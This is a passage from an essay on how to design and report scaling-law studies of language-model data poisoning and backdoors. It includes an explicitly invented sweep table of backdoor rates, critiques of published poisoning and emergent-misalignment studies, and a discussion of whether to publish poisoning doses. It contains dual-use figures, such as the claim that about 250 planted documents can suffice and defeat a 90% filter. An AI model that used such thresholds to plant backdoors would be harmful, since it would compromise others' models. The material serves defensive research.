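| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the learning-rate warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

With an exponent of 0.86, ten times the compute calls for a model about seven times as large. With 0.5, it calls for one about three times as large. (The 5.5-fold figure given earlier comes from a lower exponent, about 0.73, that Kaplan and colleagues obtained after a correction for batch size.)

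Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that the learning-rate schedule was responsible. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run's length lowered the loss but hardly changed the exponent. The exponent depended more on how the researchers counted compute, how long the warm-up lasted, and whether they tuned the optimizer for each size. Kaplan and colleagues had used a warm-up of 3,000 steps for every model. For many compute budgets, the best run was shorter than the warm-up or barely longer, so the small models trained badly. A table with warm-up and total steps side by side would have made this obvious.

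The faults were hard to see because they nearly cancelled in the plot of best loss against compute, which looked much the same before and after all the corrections. Poor tuning raised the small models' losses, while leaving out the last layer made their compute look smaller than it was.

### Unreported seed noise

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected the losses of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Models that differed only in their random seed could differ in loss by up to 4%. In one experiment they cite, doubling the training tokens of a 400M model lowered its loss by about the same amount. Without the spread between seeds, a reader can't tell whether a difference of that size is more than chance variation. A single outlier could also cause large errors in the fitted law.

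A paper that uses published checkpoints should say exactly which ones, because versions of the same model can differ. Pythia's developers re-released its 6.9B model after fixing inconsistencies in their code, and Choshen and colleagues report a 40% difference in loss between the two versions.

### What a reader needs

The core of the report is a table with one row per cell, giving the model size N, training tokens D, batch size B, steps, learning rate, dose, number of seeds, number of failed runs and measured effect. The report should also say whether N includes the embedding parameters, how long the warm-up lasted, and how many passes the model made through the special data. Per-seed results can go in an appendix. Failed runs belong in the table because failure may depend on size. If large models diverge most often at high learning rates, dropping those runs changes the comparison between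 sizes.

The report should also plot the same results against every candidate quantity, because a plot against the winning quantity alone doesn't show whether another would have looked just as good. Each plot should come with the collapse score described earlier, its uncertainty, the number of points kept and the noise floor.

A report on a crossed sweep should list the candidate quantities that the design aliases. Researchers can work out this list before training, while they can still add a cell, just as Kricheli and colleagues could screen 24 published designs from the designs' token ratios.

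The report should state the range of model sizes tested, because forecasts get worse the further they go beyond it. When Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of a 175B model in the OPT family, taking the effect of size from other work, their error was 15% using models of up to 30B and 37% using models of up to 8.7B. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated beyond the runs used to fit it. The report should also state the range of sizes over which tokens and dose varied separately, since it is often narrower.

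For a measured quantity such as KL divergence, the label on the axis isn't enough. A reader needs:

- the formula, including which model's outputs the average runs over
- the prompts, and whether any of them contain the trigger
- the number of sampled answers and the spread between repeated estimates
- whether the figure is per token or per answer

Fitted exponents need one more precaution, because very different exponents can fit the same runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and searched for alternative scaling laws that fitted at least as well as the standard method's fit. They extrapolated these laws to 300 times the largest training compute, where the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

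Part of that spread arose because the standard method hadn't found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible error still disagreed by a factor of about 75. A report on a safety sweep should therefore give the range of forecasts from all values of a and b that fit nearly as well as the best pair.

### Choosing the candidates before the large runs

A researcher who tries enough candidate axes will eventually find one that fits by chance. Suppose none of six candidates governs the effect, but each has a 10% chance of an acceptable score because the runs are few and noisy. If the tests were independent, at least one candidate would pass 47% of the time. With two possible dose ranges and two versions of the outcome, there would be 24 scores to choose from, and the chance would rise to 92%. Real candidates overlap, which would lower these figures but not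 remove the risk of a chance fit.

The researcher should do any exploring in the small pilot runs. Before starting the large runs, they should write down the candidates, the outcome, the dose range, the score and the rules for excluding runs. It also helps to write down the rate that each surviving candidate predicts for each large cell. Correct predictions from a candidate chosen in advance are much stronger evidence than the same agreement from one picked after seeing the large runs, because the advance predictions could have failed.

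Researchers sometimes have to change their plans, for example because a large run diverges. They can then report the change, when they made it, and which results they had already seen.

### A model report

Here is an invented sweep with four seeds per cell. Each batch holds 500,000 tokens (0.5M), and the special text is spread evenly through each run.

| Model | Tokens | Batch | Steps | Learning rate | Special tokens | Seeds | Failed runs | Backdoor rate |
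|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3B | 6 billion | 0.5M | 12,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 4 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.3B | 6 billion | 0.5M | 12,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 200,000 | 4 | 0 | 37% |
| 0.3B | 6 billion | 0.5M | 12,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 million | 4 | 0 | 66% |
| 0.3B | 60 billion | 0.5M | 120,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 4 | 0 | 15% |
| 0.3B | 60 billion | 0.5M | 120,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 200,000 | 4 | 0 | 47% |
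| 0.3B | 60 billion | 0.5M | 120,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 million | 4 | 0 | 59% |
| 3B | 60 billion | 0.5M | 120,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 63,000 | 4 | 0 | 33% |
| 3B | 60 billion | 0.5M | 120,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 630,000 | 4 | 0 | 45% |
| 3B | 60 billion | 0.5M | 120,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 million | 4 | 1 | 77% |

The scores come from treating each combination of size and tokens as a separate curve and predicting each point from the average of the other curves. Rates from single runs have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so noise alone would give a score near 1 and a typical gap of about 7 points. The ± figures are bootstrap standard deviations.

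| Candidate | Points kept | Score | Difference from dose | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 8 | 0.88 | – | 7.0 points |
| Summed learning rate | 8 | 0.98 | 0.1 ± 0.5 | 7.5 points |
| Dose per parameter | 8 | 3.9 | 3.0 ± 1.8 | 13.6 points |
| Share | 7 | 5.3 | 4.4 ± 2.5 | 16.5 points |

The written conclusion could be this short:

> The sweep does not show whether dose or summed learning rate better predicts the backdoor rate. Plotted against either one, the rates for the 0.3B and 3B models agree to within seed noise. Share and dose per parameter fit worse than dose in about 95% of bootstrap redraws. The sweep cannot separate steps from total tokens because the batch size never changed, and it cannot separate dose from the number of updates that contain special text because special documents rarely shared a batch. Total tokens varied separately from model size only at 0.3B. For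 a 30B model with a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 200,000 special tokens, dose predicts a backdoor rate of about 41% and summed learning rate predicts about 31%, but no run tested a model larger than 3B. One 3B run diverged and was replaced by a run with a new seed. The researchers chose the four candidates, the dose range and the score before training any 3B model.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.98 is not enough to conclude that dose governs the effect. The 3B model used half the learning rate, which shifts its curve sideways but changes the rates by only about 7 points, roughly the size of the noise. A better test is to train the 0.3B model on 6 billion tokens at a quarter of its usual learning rate, with 200,000 special tokens. The two candidates again predict rates of about 41% and 31%. Detecting that difference would take about 12 seeds, which together use an eighth of the compute of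 a single 3B run.

### Wording that matches the runs

Claims about scale often extend beyond the cells that were tested. In their abstract, Souly and colleagues write that poisoning attacks need a near-constant number of documents "regardless of dataset size". Their fine-tuning runs support this over a hundredfold range of data, but their pretraining runs support it over only a fourfold range. The table compares careful and careless wording of some of the results described earlier.

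| Study | The data support | The data do not support |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Dose lined up the pretraining curves from 0.6B to 13B; tokens varied separately only up to 2B. | The dose an attacker needs never depends on the size of the model or its training set. |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence for 1.2B and 6B policies. | A KL limit that is safe for a small policy is safe for a large one. |
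| Schreiber and Goldstein | After training on insecure code, the two largest open models, both from DeepSeek, showed the largest effects of any open model. | Emergent misalignment increases with model size. |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | No 4B run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. | Tool-call backdoors need at least 750 examples. |

The careful versions are only slightly longer, and they show which run to do next. For the first row, that could be a 7B or 13B model with a different number of tokens.

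### Publishing the doses

A full table of poisoning doses could show attackers how much text they need to plant. Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their paper could encourage more attempts. They published anyway, partly because the attacks were already in the literature and other researchers had already argued that poisoning pretraining data was practical. They also note that they released no code or data that might help an attacker and did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training.

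They mainly argue that publicity helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, while a defender can inspect the dataset and the trained model afterwards. Defenders who believe an attack is impossible won't look for it. Defenders also need to know that a defence must work against a constant number of poisoned documents, however large the dataset.

This seems right for doses. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can often plant more text, but a defender needs to know the threshold to judge whether a filter is good enough. If 250 documents are enough for an attack, a filter that removes 90% of 2,500 planted documents still lets the attack through. The argument is weaker for models whose weights are already public, because the developer can't recall the copies. Later researchers also can't assume that post-training would remove their backdoors,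 since the agentic backdoors of Hu and colleagues survived three further stages of it.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the sizes, doses, results for each seed, failed runs and analysis code, but withhold the poisoned text and the scripts that generate it. Readers can then recompute every score and test other candidate quantities. They can't repeat the training exactly, but the authors can share the withheld material privately with developers and other research groups who want to check the result.
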